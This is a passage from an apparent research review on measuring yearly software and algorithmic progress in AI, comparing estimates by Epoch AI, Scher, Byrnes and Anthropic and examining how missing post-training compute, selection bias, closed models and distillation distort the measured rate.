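They took k from the Llama models because Meta trained each generation at several sizes with one recipe, so differences in capability within a generation should come from compute. They then used k to calculate b for every model with a compute estimate. Among the models that led in capability, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives software progress of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6-fold a year.

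That rate depends heavily on k. It is 5-fold using the first Llama generation alone, 4-fold using Llama 2 and 20-fold using Llama 3.1. The three 95% intervals together span 1-fold to 50-fold.

The growth of training compute offers a rough check on the estimate of 6-fold software progress a year. The capability of the leading models rose by 0.55 units a year, so if software contributed 0.297, compute contributed the other 0.253. That implies compute grew exp(0.253 / 0.168), or 4.5-fold, a year, which matches a common estimate. The match is partly luck, because the two slopes come from somewhat different sets of models, but it suggests that 6-fold isn't wildly out of line with the rest of the data.

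Other analysis choices give different rates from the same data. Estimating k from all models at once, instead of within families, gives k = 0.22 and a rate of only 2.7-fold a year. This k is probably too high, because the fit attributes improvements in software to compute, as Ho and Berg's curves did. Fitting compute and date together with ordinary least squares gives 20-fold a year, but this fit cannot separate their effects well because compute and software both improved steadily over the same years. Adding distilled models, which the main estimate leaves out, makes little difference, giving about 5-fold a year.

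Two other studies fitted formulas of this kind. In 2024, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that software progress from pre-training alone was 3-fold a year, using language models released between 2012 and 2023, before the first reasoning models. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker also estimated 3-fold a year in a 2025 paper on how slower compute growth would affect the length of tasks AI can complete.

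The table brings the estimates together. Epoch AI is the source for the intervals in the first and last rows.

| Study | Yearly rate | Interval | Capability data | Method | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | 3 | 1.5 to 64 (95%) | Language models, 2012–2023 | Fitted formula | Excluded |
| Ho and colleagues, main estimate | 6 | 1 to 50 (95%, across Llama generations) | 38 benchmarks on one scale | Fitted formula | In the scores |
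| Ho and colleagues, least squares | 20 | 7 to 40 (95%) | Same | Fitted formula | In the scores |
| Ho and colleagues, direct check | 10 (median) | 2 to 400 (range of results) | Same | Tracking compute | In the scores |
| Scher (2025) | 16 (median), nearly 60 (weighted mean), 20 (own judgement) | 2 to 200 (80%, own judgement) | Artificial Analysis index, 2023–2025 | Tracking compute | In the scores |
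| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | 3 | 2 to 40 (95%) | Length of tasks | Fitted formula | Partly in the scores |

### In the scores but not in the compute

Apart from the 2024 study, all of these estimates use scores from post-trained models, so better post-training raises them. But the compute figures are mostly for pre-training, which is why Epoch AI warns that all the estimates may largely reflect pre-training.

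Suppose a developer keeps the same base model and adds a round of RL that raises its capability by 0.1 units. The recorded compute doesn't change, so b rises by 0.1, and the formula gives a saving of exp(0.1 / 0.168), or 1.8-fold. It gives the same saving whether the developer found a better RL method or ran the old one for ten times as long. The constant k doesn't help distinguish these cases, because it comes from models that differ in pre-training compute and so measures the effect of more pre-training, not more RL.

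Dividing total software progress by pre-training progress doesn't give a reliable estimate of post-training's contribution. If software as a whole improves 6-fold a year and pre-training 3-fold, post-training contributes a factor of 2, and if the total is 20-fold, it contributes nearly 7. One problem is that the 3-fold figure covers 2012 to 2023, while the totals mostly cover later years, when pre-training may have improved faster or slower. The intervals are also too wide. Dividing a total of 1 to 50 by a pre-training rate of 1.5 to 64 gives anything from 0.02 to 33. The extremes are unlikely to occur together, but the calculation still can't rule out the plainly false conclusion that post-training made models worse.

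A change in the trend might be better evidence of post-training's contribution. Ho and colleagues tested for an acceleration among leading models and found that capability rose by 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.689 afterwards. If compute contributed 0.253 units a year throughout, software progress went from about 1.8-fold to 13-fold a year. Reasoning training is an obvious possible cause, but the break comes several months before the first reasoning models. The acceleration also may not be real, since the test found one in 38% of simulated datasets that had none. And because the calculation holds compute growth constant, any growth in RL compute would appear as software progress.

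Even a real acceleration might not last, because a one-off gain can look like a high yearly rate. Suppose pre-training improves 3-fold every year, and reasoning training adds a single 10-fold gain, about what Ho and Berg estimated for the first reasoning models on maths and science tests. The average yearly rate is then 30-fold over a one-year window that contains the jump, 6.5-fold over three years, and 4.4-fold over six. A measured rate of around 6-fold a year could therefore reflect either steady gains from post-training or one large gain with no further gains after it.

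### Anthropic's informal factor of 3

Anthropic's estimate for post-training appears in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company will apply as its models become more capable. Version 2.0, from October 2024, included a threshold for AI that could dramatically speed up AI development, and Anthropic needed a normal speed to compare it with. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post about the new version, quotes the footnote that supplies one for the period from 2018 to early 2024:

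4.2 (training compute) × 2.8 (algorithms) × 3 (post-training enhancements) = 35-fold a year

A model would cross the threshold if it could bring about two years of this growth in one, which is 35², or roughly 1,000-fold.

Anthropic cites references for the first two factors. The 2.8 is the yearly rate implied by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' finding that the compute needed for pre-training halves every eight months. Anthropic describes the 3 only as an "informal estimate". Because it trains frontier models, it may have had good internal evidence for that figure, but no one outside the company can check.

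The footnote also doesn't fit well with the rest of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which defines an increase in effective compute by how much a pretrained model improves and says the company plans to track this during pre-training. Many post-training gains would not appear in such a measure, although the 35-fold baseline includes them.

Version 2.1, which the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) dates to March 2025, kept the 35-fold baseline. In version 3, Anthropic describes the threshold as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year. Readers can understand that description without knowing how much of the progress came from post-training, so the factor of 3 now matters much less to the policy.

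It is also unclear when the 3-fold annual growth is supposed to have started. Over six years, it would produce a total gain of 729-fold. But most of the post-training methods in Davidson and colleagues' survey date from 2022 and 2023. If post-training had produced a total gain of only 20-fold by 2024, the average over six years would be 1.6-fold a year, though the rate in the last two or three years would have been much higher.

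### Multiplying it with a pre-training rate

Forecasters have used the factor of 3 anyway. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) start from training compute that grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithms that improve 3-fold a year, so effective compute from pre-training grows more than 10-fold a year. They then multiply by Anthropic's factor of 3 and conclude that the best models improve as if training compute were growing more than 30-fold a year.

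They apply the same reasoning to the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Compute grew roughly 10,000-fold, and better pre-training algorithms bring the increase in effective compute to between 100,000-fold and a million-fold. For post-training, they count only the 2.75 years between GPT-3 and GPT-4, which gives a factor of 3^2.75, or about 20, and brings the total increase in effective compute to around ten million-fold. Counting from GPT-3 makes sense because most of the relevant methods came after it.

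This multiplication doesn't count the same stage twice, because their 3-fold rate for algorithms comes from the 2024 study of pre-training. Replacing that rate with a newer one, without changing the rest of the calculation, would cause double counting. The 6-fold estimate already includes whatever post-training added to the scores, so multiplying it by 3 gives 18-fold and counts those gains again.

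Growth in compute can cause a similar problem. If the 4.5-fold growth in training compute includes RL, and someone estimates the gain from post-training from score improvements, they count the benefit of a larger RL run twice, as compute and as efficiency. This error would have been small in 2023, when developers used little RL compute, but it grows with RL's share of training compute.

Estimates can also count inference compute twice. In calculating how fast the total research effort of AI systems is growing, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the compute needed to run a model at a given capability falls 10-fold each year and that the compute available for running models grows 2.5-fold, so the number of AI "researchers" could grow 25-fold. Including a factor of 3 for post-training raises this to 75-fold. But as they point out, many post-training methods work by making better use of inference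 compute. If the whole factor of 3 came from answers three times as long, the same chips could run only a third as many models at once, and research effort measured this way would grow only 25-fold. Their summary of current rates leaves out the factor of 3 and gives at least 25-fold, and their moderate scenario for the next decade assumes at least 12-fold.

### Anson Ho's estimate of 10-fold a year

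Anson Ho, who worked on both the 2024 and 2025 studies, gave his overall judgement in the Epoch AI post in early 2026. He thinks software improves about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold, after accounting for all training compute, including post-training. He adds that his estimate might change from day to day.

He bases the 10 on several kinds of evidence rather than a formula. He argues that methods with different weaknesses all give rates of several-fold a year, and that results from computer vision are similar. He also compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model that OpenAI released in 2025. The newer model took about the same amount of training compute and does much better on MMLU, a knowledge test. Using other GPT models to convert that lead into a rate of software progress gives 2- to 5-fold a year. Since the published studies don't fully capture post-training,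 he has some reason to go higher than their lower estimates.

His definition is stricter than theirs because it accounts for all training compute, so gains from a larger RL run shouldn't count as software progress. Nobody has the data to calculate a rate this way, so his estimate combines a guess about how much RL compute has grown with one about how much methods have improved. He doesn't give either guess separately.

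Ho himself finds the implications odd. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so progress of 10-fold a year would make DeepSeek-V3's software about a million times more efficient. The two models' designs don't seem different enough to explain that. He thinks better data and some gains growing with scale explain much of the difference, but he isn't sure they account for all of it. When Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their experiments on model design to 10²³ FLOP, they found progress of only 2.23-fold a year. They didn't test post-training, and they took their figure for better data from other work.

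If design accounts for 2.23-fold and the total is 10-fold, data and post-training would together have to contribute a factor of about 4.5 a year.

### Steven Byrnes's sceptical account

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks the usual rates are misleading. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (February 2026), he estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm have made training less than 10 times more efficient since 2018, or about 30% better a year, excluding the transformer itself and a later correction to the balance between model size and data. He credits mixture-of-experts designs with a factor of 2 or 3, a group of five smaller changes with less than 1.5 and everything else with about 2. Byrnes says he wrote the post quickly and isn't an expert in training language models.

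He puts most other progress in separate categories. Better data and distillation matter a lot, but he doesn't know how much. Techniques that make better use of particular chips save money but can't keep improving exponentially, because a chip can't be more than 100% busy. He lists RL from human feedback and RL with checkable rewards among the changes that can't really be measured as efficiency.

Byrnes also suspects double counting in an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who guessed in 2025 that software progress was about 4-fold a year. Suppose a company buys more chips, and utilisation falls from 60% to 40% because the larger number is harder to coordinate. If its engineers then get utilisation back to 60%, the company might record a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency, even though utilisation is only back where it started and the new chips already count as growth in compute.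 The same could happen with RL, where utilisation is often very low and engineers have plenty of room to raise it. Byrnes says he is guessing at what Amodei included.

As a check on his account, he compares GPT-2 with nanochat, a small open model that matches it on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat costs $73, which is about 600 times less. He suggests a possible breakdown:

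6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (better use of chips) × 8 (better data) = 600

Excluding hardware, the gain is 100-fold over seven years, or 1.9-fold a year. It falls to 1.7-fold a year if we also exclude better use of chips, which doesn't reduce FLOP. Only the 600-fold total was observed, and Byrnes chose the four factors to show that his account could fit it. The comparison is also with a very small model, so it would miss any gains that appear only at larger scale.

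Byrnes and Ho disagree less than their numbers suggest. Both think better data explains a lot of the progress, and both think researchers have mistaken the transformer's growing advantage for a stream of new ideas. Much of the remaining difference arises because Ho's 10-fold figure includes data and post-training, while Byrnes's 30% excludes both.

Byrnes is right that some gains from post-training have no equivalent in pre-training compute, such as when a base model would fail a task at any size. But on many benchmarks one can still calculate a compute-equivalent gain (CEG), as Davidson and colleagues did, which is a measure of efficiency. Excluding post-training makes the yearly rate easier to define but less useful for predicting what the next models can do.

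### A forecast that has come due

Scher also made a prediction that could have tested his estimate. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored about 66 on the Artificial Analysis index in September 2025, and its training took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. He predicted that by 29 September 2026, some model would score 65 with 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, about a twentieth of that compute, and gave an 80% interval of 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴. A critic of his method predicted 3 × 10²³, with an interval of 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴.

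The date has passed, but the forecasts can't be scored directly because Artificial Analysis has since changed the index. In late September 2026, the best model on the current version, Claude Opus 5.5, scored only 58. To score the forecasts, someone would have to test recent small models on the old version and estimate how much compute each took.

The result might not do much to settle the disagreement between Scher and the critic, because the critic's central forecast implies a 13-fold improvement, close to Scher's 20-fold. If the true rate were 3-fold, the minimum compute would be about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is inside Scher's interval and only just outside the critic's.

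### How the rate affects estimates of the returns to AI research

The choice of rate matters most for a debate about what happens if AI systems take over AI research. Better software would make the systems more capable or more numerous, and they could then improve the software further. Whether this process speeds up or fizzles out depends on the returns to research, r. If doubling all the research effort so far makes software 2^r times as efficient, then

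r = ln(yearly growth in efficiency) / ln(yearly growth in cumulative research effort)

Above 1, progress accelerates even with a fixed amount of compute. Below 1, it slows down.

Suppose cumulative research effort grows 4-fold a year (an invented figure). Then r is 0.8 if software improves 3-fold a year and 1.7 if it improves 10-fold. Published estimates of r used the 3-fold rate from 2024, which Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson have pointed out is probably too low. In the Epoch AI post, Ho writes that moving to 10-fold should raise the estimates several-fold. With this formula, the increase is ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1-fold, however fast research effort grows, which is still enough to move many estimates from below 1 to above it.

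But r should include only the progress that research effort produced. If half of a 10-fold gain came from larger RL runs, research contributed 5-fold, and r in the example falls from 1.7 to 1.2. Ho similarly argues that some pre-training gains appeared only because developers scaled up compute, so existing models of the feedback loop overstate research's contribution. Weighing this against the faster rate, he now considers a runaway acceleration less likely than before, though he doesn't rule it out.

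## How does missing compute data distort the estimated rate?

A simple formula gives the size of the error that undisclosed post-training compute can cause in an estimate of yearly software progress. Further errors come from how developers choose their compute budgets and from the small, uneven set of models with compute estimates.

### Spending that looks like better software

Suppose a model's capability depends on its pre-training compute, its post-training compute and its release date:

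capability = a × log₁₀ C_pre + b × log₁₀ C_post + (g_pre + g_post) × t

A tenfold increase in pre-training compute adds *a* points, and a tenfold increase in post-training compute adds *b* points. Each year, better pre-training methods and data add *g_pre* points, and better post-training adds *g_post* points. Since *a* points are worth one order of magnitude (OOM) of pre-training compute, the true rate of software progress is (*g_pre* + *g_post*) / *a* OOMs a year.

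Now suppose a researcher can't see C_post, and that it grows by r OOMs a year independently of C_pre. Then log₁₀ C_post is a starting value plus r × t, and the formula becomes

capability = constant + a × log₁₀ C_pre + (g_pre + g_post + b × r) × t

The researcher can estimate only the total coefficient on t, so they count b × r as software progress even though it comes from larger RL runs. Ho and colleagues fitted a least-squares formula of this form, with training compute and release date as its only inputs.

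Suppose, with invented numbers, that a = 1, b = 0.3 and r = 1, and that software improves by 0.5 OOMs a year (10^0.5, or 3.2-fold). The fitted trend is then 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.8 OOMs a year, or 6.3-fold, which is twice the true 3.2-fold rate. If software hadn't improved at all, the estimate would still be 2-fold a year.

The table shows what the researcher would measure with other values of b and r, when the true rate is always 3.2-fold.

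| Value of post-training compute | RL compute grows 0.5 OOMs a year | 1 OOM a year | 2 OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0.1 | 3.5-fold | 4.0-fold | 5.0-fold |
| b = 0.3 | 4.5-fold | 6.3-fold | 13-fold |
| b = 1 | 10-fold | 32-fold | 316-fold |

Nobody outside the leading companies knows which cell is closest to the truth. Ord's rule for RL returns implies that b is about a third of a. But Epoch AI wrote that with the first reasoning methods, developers could triple post-training compute and gain at least as much as from tripling pre-training compute, which would make b at least as large as a for a while. A value of 1 for r isn't unreasonably high either, given the tenfold increase from o1 to o3 within months.

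Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* adds that such growth can't last. Once reasoning training uses about as much compute as the largest training runs, its compute can grow only as fast as training compute in general, about 4-fold a year. In the invented example, r would fall from 1 to 0.6 and the measured rate from 6.3-fold to 4.8-fold a year. Someone watching the trend would think research had slowed, though software was still improving 3.2-fold a year.

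The error is smaller, or takes a different form, if post-training compute rises and falls with pre-training compute. Suppose the ratio of post-training to pre-training compute is the same for every model. The fit then attributes the effect of both to pre-training compute, so its estimate of a is 1.3 and the rate is 0.5 / 1.3 = 0.38 OOMs a year, or 2.4-fold. This is lower than 3.2-fold, but it is the correct answer to a slightly different question, which is how much a developer could cut both kinds of compute together. The missing data therefore caused little error while post-training was a small and fairly constant share of the total. It has been a serious problem since RL compute started to grow faster than pre-training compute, because it now makes software progress look too fast.

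Publishing the post-training FLOP of each model would remove only part of the error. If C_post rises steadily every year, it is so closely correlated with t that a fit can't separate the benefits of larger runs from those of better methods. Separating them also requires an independent value for b, from runs in which the RL compute changes but the method doesn't. Olmo 3's extended RL run is a small public example.

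### Why final scores can't divide the gain by stage

Even a researcher who knew C_post and b exactly couldn't work out g_pre and g_post separately from the scores of finished models, however many models were in the dataset. Both rates multiply the same t, so only their sum affects the predicted score. Every model gets the same predicted score whether pre-training contributes 0.4 OOMs a year and post-training 0.1, or the reverse.

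In this formula, a base model's capability is a × log₁₀ C_pre + g_pre × t, so the trend in base-model scores at fixed pre-training compute would give g_pre directly. Suppose, continuing the invented example, that this trend is 0.3 points a year and the gap between base and finished models widens by 0.5 points a year. If C_post is unknown, we can conclude only that post-training added 0.5 points a year, through more compute, better methods or both. If we know that C_post grew tenfold over the year, and b is 0.3, then larger post-training runs account for 0.3 of those points and better methods for the other 0.2.

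The formula still assumes that the two gains are additive. Shen and colleagues found in chess that models with better pre-training gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute, so b probably depends on pre-training. The formula has no term for this dependence, so the fit may add the extra gain to a, to b or to the time trend, depending on which models are in the sample.

A crossed experiment, like the four-way comparison of old and new base models and recipes, does not need the formula. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (Akter, Prabhumoye et al., 2025) studied the effect of introducing reasoning data at different stages of training. According to NVIDIA's project page, the team pre-trained a series of 8-billion-parameter models from scratch on 1 trillion tokens, with controlled differences in the amount and diversity of reasoning data. Because the team chose what went into each stage, improvements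 can be traced to the stage that produced them. Measuring a yearly rate this way would require repeating the experiment with pre-training and post-training recipes from different years, at several levels of compute.

### Adding the two kinds of compute together

A simpler approach is to use the sum of pre-training and post-training compute as the model's training compute. Suppose outsiders know only that post-training took between 10% and 200% as much compute as pre-training. The lower figure is close to DeepSeek's claim for V3.2, and the upper is a guess at what a developer that relied very heavily on RL might use. The total is then between 1.1 and 3 times the pre-training compute, so it is uncertain by a factor of 3 / 1.1, or about 2.7.

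For comparison, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts gains in algorithmic efficiency at roughly 2- to 6-fold a year, and the main estimate for pre-training alone is 3-fold. Not knowing one model's post-training compute can therefore matter about as much as a year of progress at the lower published rates.

Aaron Scher checked his estimate by comparing two Alibaba models. Qwen3-30B-A3B outperforms Qwen2.5-72B, released about 7.5 months earlier, with roughly one-eleventh of the training compute. At that pace, the compute needed for a given performance would fall about 46-fold a year. Scher had no post-training figures for these models, so he added 10% to the older model's pre-training compute, and his total for the newer one is also consistent with adding 10%. If the newer model's post-training had instead used twice as much compute as its pre-training, the reduction would have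 been only 4-fold over the 7.5 months, or about 9-fold a year. Twice is probably far too high for this model, but the example shows that a 2.7-fold uncertainty in compute can become a 5-fold uncertainty in the yearly rate when the two models are less than a year apart.

The same uncertainty affects the yearly rate less over a longer period. Over four years, a factor of 2.7 changes the yearly rate by a factor of only 1.3. A longer period doesn't reduce the distortion in the earlier derivation, because the missing compute adds b × r to the trend every year while it keeps growing.

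Leaving out post-training compute makes progress look too fast if the newer model used relatively more of it, which is likely since reasoning models arrived, and too slow if the older model did.

Even the exact total wouldn't be enough to tell better methods from extra RL, because a FLOP of RL and a FLOP of pre-training don't improve the model equally. With b = 0.3, a tenfold increase in RL compute improves the model as much as doubling pre-training compute. If RL starts at 1% of pre-training compute, that increase raises the total by only 9%, so most of the doubling looks like software progress. In a sense it is, since the developer has found a better way to divide its compute, but the gain ends once the division is about right. If RL starts equal to pre-training, the same increase raises the total 5.5-fold, and software appears to get worse. Researchers could tell these cases apart if they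 had separate FLOP figures for each stage.

### Developers choose their compute after testing their methods

Another error would remain even if every developer published its compute. Whitfill pointed out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (August 2025) that developers don't choose the size of a training run at random. They first test their methods in small experiments, and the results can affect how much compute or data they use.

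The 2024 study of pre-training by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues treats the quality of methods as a function of the date, so that every developer has equally good methods in any given year. Whitfill lets developers differ. He simplifies the study's formula so that a model's loss (its error in predicting text) depends only on the amount of training data D and the quality of the methods:

ln(loss) = constant − β × ln D − β_year × year − β × ε

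Here β is the return to more data, and ε is how far a developer's methods are ahead of or behind the average for that year. The rate of progress is β_year / β. Researchers can't observe ε, so they leave it out of the fit. If ε is correlated with D, the estimate of β includes some of the effect of the methods, which makes it too high or too low.

Whitfill proves that the estimated rate of progress is too low if developers with better methods also train on more data, and too high if they train on less. This result requires that datasets grow over time, that more data and better methods both help, and that the correlation between the two isn't too strongly negative.

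A researcher who attributes one developer's lead over another entirely to compute will underestimate software progress if the developer with more compute also has better methods, and overestimate it if its methods are worse. As an invented example, suppose that ten times as much compute raises capability by 1 point, that compute grows by 0.6 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, and that better software adds 0.5 points a year. Average capability then rises by 1.1 points a year, and the true rate of software progress is 0.5 OOMs, or 3.2-fold, a year. If a developer with ten times its rival's compute also has methods that are better by 0.25 points, it leads by 1.25 points, and the researcher concludes that ten times the compute adds 1.25 points. Compute growth then seems to explain 0.75 of the yearly 1.1 points, which leaves 0.35 for software. Dividing by 1.25 gives 0.28 OOMs, or 1.9-fold, a year.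 If the developer's methods are instead worse by 0.25 points, the same steps give 7.4-fold.

Whitfill thinks the correlation between training scale and algorithm quality could be positive or negative. Companies that can collect and prepare the largest datasets may also be the best at designing algorithms. But a company with much better methods might be able to release the leading model after a modest training run, and would then have little reason to pay for a larger one.

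To see how large the bias could be, he simulated results using the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study and a true rate of progress of 45% a year. He varied the correlation between data and quality, and fitted the usual formula 1,000 times for each value. The average estimate was 16.5% a year with a correlation of 0.5 and 93% with a correlation of −0.5. These figures depend on how much he assumed developers' methods differ, and he asks readers not to take them too seriously.

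Whitfill also found a hint that the real bias is upwards. Experiments that vary the amount of data but keep the algorithm fixed, so that selection can't affect them, give a β of about 0.37, while the 2024 study estimated about 0.04. The rate of progress is β_year / β, so a β nine times too small would make the rate nine times too fast. Software that seems to improve 3-fold every year would then really take nine years to improve 3-fold, or about 1.13-fold a year.

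He calls this very much a first-pass argument, because the two values of β could differ for many reasons. The 2024 study attributed the difference to the scale of the models in its dataset. In the Epoch AI post, Anson Ho nevertheless called this criticism of his own study "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

There is reason to doubt that selection accounts for the whole factor of nine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that training datasets have grown by an average of 2.5-fold a year. In Whitfill's simplified formula, that growth alone would cut the loss by about 29% a year if β were 0.37. But the 2024 study's β of 0.04, together with the rate of progress that Whitfill attributes to it, implies a total cut of only about 7% a year. If both figures were right, better methods would have made models worse. The simplified formula may be at fault, since it leaves out the part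 of the loss that no amount of training removes, and the experimental 0.37 describes only the rest. Whitfill's sign rule is therefore more reliable than his factor of nine.

As remedies, he suggests running experiments in which researchers randomly assign compute or algorithms, or finding events that change how much compute a developer uses without changing its methods. A delayed chip delivery might qualify, if the developer didn't also use the delay to improve its methods.

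Controlled experiments can also show how a gain changes with scale. Gundlach and colleagues point out that the compute used for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, so the growing benefit of older innovations that work better at larger scale appears as new progress in a fit that uses release date as an input. The fit therefore overstates what research alone would have achieved at fixed compute.

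### The same bias in RL budgets

Whitfill's note doesn't discuss RL, but the same problem should arise there. A developer can try an RL method in a short run, extrapolate the curve and then decide how much compute to give it. If promising methods get larger budgets, a researcher who knows the budgets will credit too much of the improvement to compute and too little to the methods, so post-training software will seem to improve more slowly than it does. If a developer with an efficient method stops early because the model is already good enough, the software will seem to improve faster than it does.

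RL methods can also affect how much pre-training a developer does, and they seem to have reduced it for GPT-5. When better software coincides with less pre-training compute, the estimated rate should be too high according to Whitfill's rule. One example doesn't show how common this is across the industry. To remove the bias, a developer would have to run old and new RL methods on the same base model with budgets fixed in advance, including methods that looked poor in the first trials.

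### Closed models drop out of the data

These studies usually have to exclude models without a compute estimate, which is why many leading closed models are missing. The effect on the estimated rate depends on whether a missing model was released early or late in the period studied.

Suppose a closed model reaches a certain score in January 2024 using 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but nobody outside the company can estimate that figure. The first model with known compute reaches the score in July with 10²⁵ FLOP, and another does so the following January with 10²⁴. Among the known models, the compute used to reach the score fell 10-fold in six months, a rate of 100-fold a year. With the closed model included, it fell 3-fold in a year. Omitting an early model always makes the measured rate too high if that model used less compute than the one that replaces it as the starting point. Omitting a late, efficient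 model makes the measured rate too low.

Scher's dataset has gaps of the first kind. GPT-4 is the first model in it to pass the scores of 5, 10, 15 and 20 on the Artificial Analysis index. GPT-3.5 Turbo had already passed 5 with a score of 8.3, but it has no compute estimate. Scher gave the lowest score levels less weight for this reason. He also thinks o1 would have come before xAI's Grok 3 at a higher score level, and that it plausibly used less compute. Including o1 would have made the line for that level less steep.

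Developers could fix this by publishing approximate compute figures for old models, which should reveal less to competitors than figures for current ones. Until then, researchers can try a range of plausible values for each missing figure and see how much their results change.

### A month's difference turned into a yearly rate

GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. Ho and colleagues warn against estimating the rate of progress from this pair alone, which would imply that software improves 5-fold a month, or about 244 million-fold (5¹²) a year. The difference in compute reflects the two companies' existing methods and their choices about how much compute to use, rather than a fivefold gain in OpenAI's training efficiency that month.

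An error in a compute estimate distorts the yearly rate more when the models are closer together in time. If the estimate is wrong by a factor of k and the models are t years apart, the yearly rate is wrong by a factor of k^(1/t). A twofold error changes the rate by a factor of about 1.4 if the models are two years apart and 4,096 if they are one month apart.

Scher's figure of 30,000-fold a year has a similar origin. Grok 3 was the first model in his data to pass a score of 45, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed it about a week later with much less estimated compute. At a score of 50, he found a rate of 2.1-fold a year from two models released within about five weeks of each other. When he added models with less certain compute estimates, including Grok 4, the rate rose to 2.65 × 10¹⁶-fold a year. He gave the score of 50 no weight in his main result.

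Differences between companies and random mistakes can push a single estimate of the rate up or down. But when researchers track the least compute needed to reach a score, underestimates of compute are more likely to affect the result, because the model with the lowest figure sets the record. An underestimate for a recent model makes progress look too fast. In an early version of his analysis, Scher found rates of about 200-fold a year because a couple of models had compute figures that he later judged to be wrong. Researchers can reduce the problem by including more models over a longer period and checking the compute figure for every model that sets a record. They can also compare successive models from one company, so that differences between companies don't appear as progress.

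### Do a few wasteful models drive the result?

Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind and a co-author of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, argued in the comments on Scher's post that Scher's high rates came mainly from two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Their developers were widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods by using a lot of compute, so later models could match them with much less compute without unusual progress in software. Shah suggested reporting one rate for catching up with Llama or Grok and another for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

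Scher had already recalculated his results without each record-setting model in turn. Llama 3.1 405B affected the rate at only one level, and Grok 3 affected that rate more. Without Grok 3, the rate at that level was still about 3,000-fold a year. The rates at three other levels, which neither model affected, were 17-, 26- and 17-fold. When he then removed both models completely, the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold, and the median stayed at 16-fold.

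Shah accepted that his claim had been wrong, but he thought the average had fallen a lot for the removal of two models, and he preferred the median. He also had other reasons to think the rates were too high. Developers may have tuned later models more closely to the benchmarks, and reasoning models partly replace training compute with inference compute. In the Qwen comparison, the newer model generated about 60 million tokens on the index's tests, compared with 8.5 million for the older one.

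Scher and Shah also disagreed about how missing closed models affect the estimate. Including o1, Scher's example, would lower the measured rate, while Shah would usually expect such gaps to make estimates too low. Either can be right, depending on which models are missing.

The exchange makes it unlikely that two wasteful models explain the median of 16-fold. It doesn't make the average of nearly 60-fold much more reliable, because that average still depends on a level where the rate is in the thousands.

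The estimate by Ho and colleagues also depends on which models they follow. Their main estimate, 6-fold a year, is based on the most capable models of each period. When they instead followed the models with the best software for their compute, the central estimate rose to 9-fold a year, with a range of 3 to 40. The two groups contain different models because a company can lead in capability by using more compute than anyone else, so the groups needn't improve at the same speed.

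### The teacher's compute

Leaving out the teacher's compute overstates the saving from distillation, as in DistilBERT's apparent 33-fold saving. If the teacher took 100 units of compute and the student 3, the total is 103 units, slightly more than for the teacher alone. If the teacher's compute were split equally among ten such students, each would account for 13 units, and the saving would be about 8-fold.

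The right figure depends on the question. Scher includes distilled models because he wants to know how quickly others can catch up, and later developers can normally learn from existing models. For that purpose, the teacher's compute can be left out because it has already been used. At the frontier, where there is no better model to learn from, the 33-fold figure overstates the rate of progress.

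Ho and colleagues tried to avoid this distortion by excluding distilled models, but developers often don't say whether a model was distilled. Ho and colleagues mention, for example, that OpenAI may have partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5. Many recent models have also learned from unknown amounts of synthetic data, so there is no obvious cutoff for excluding models. Including the known distilled models changed their estimate little, but the unknown ones could still affect it.

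The error affects post-training in particular, because a student can skip most of the RL behind its teacher's answers. To make a correction possible, developers would need to name the teacher and report both its training compute and the compute used to generate the data. Researchers could also train one student on a teacher's answers and another without them, giving the second student extra compute equal to what the teacher used to generate those answers. If the first student still performed better, the difference would show how much it gained from the teacher's earlier training.
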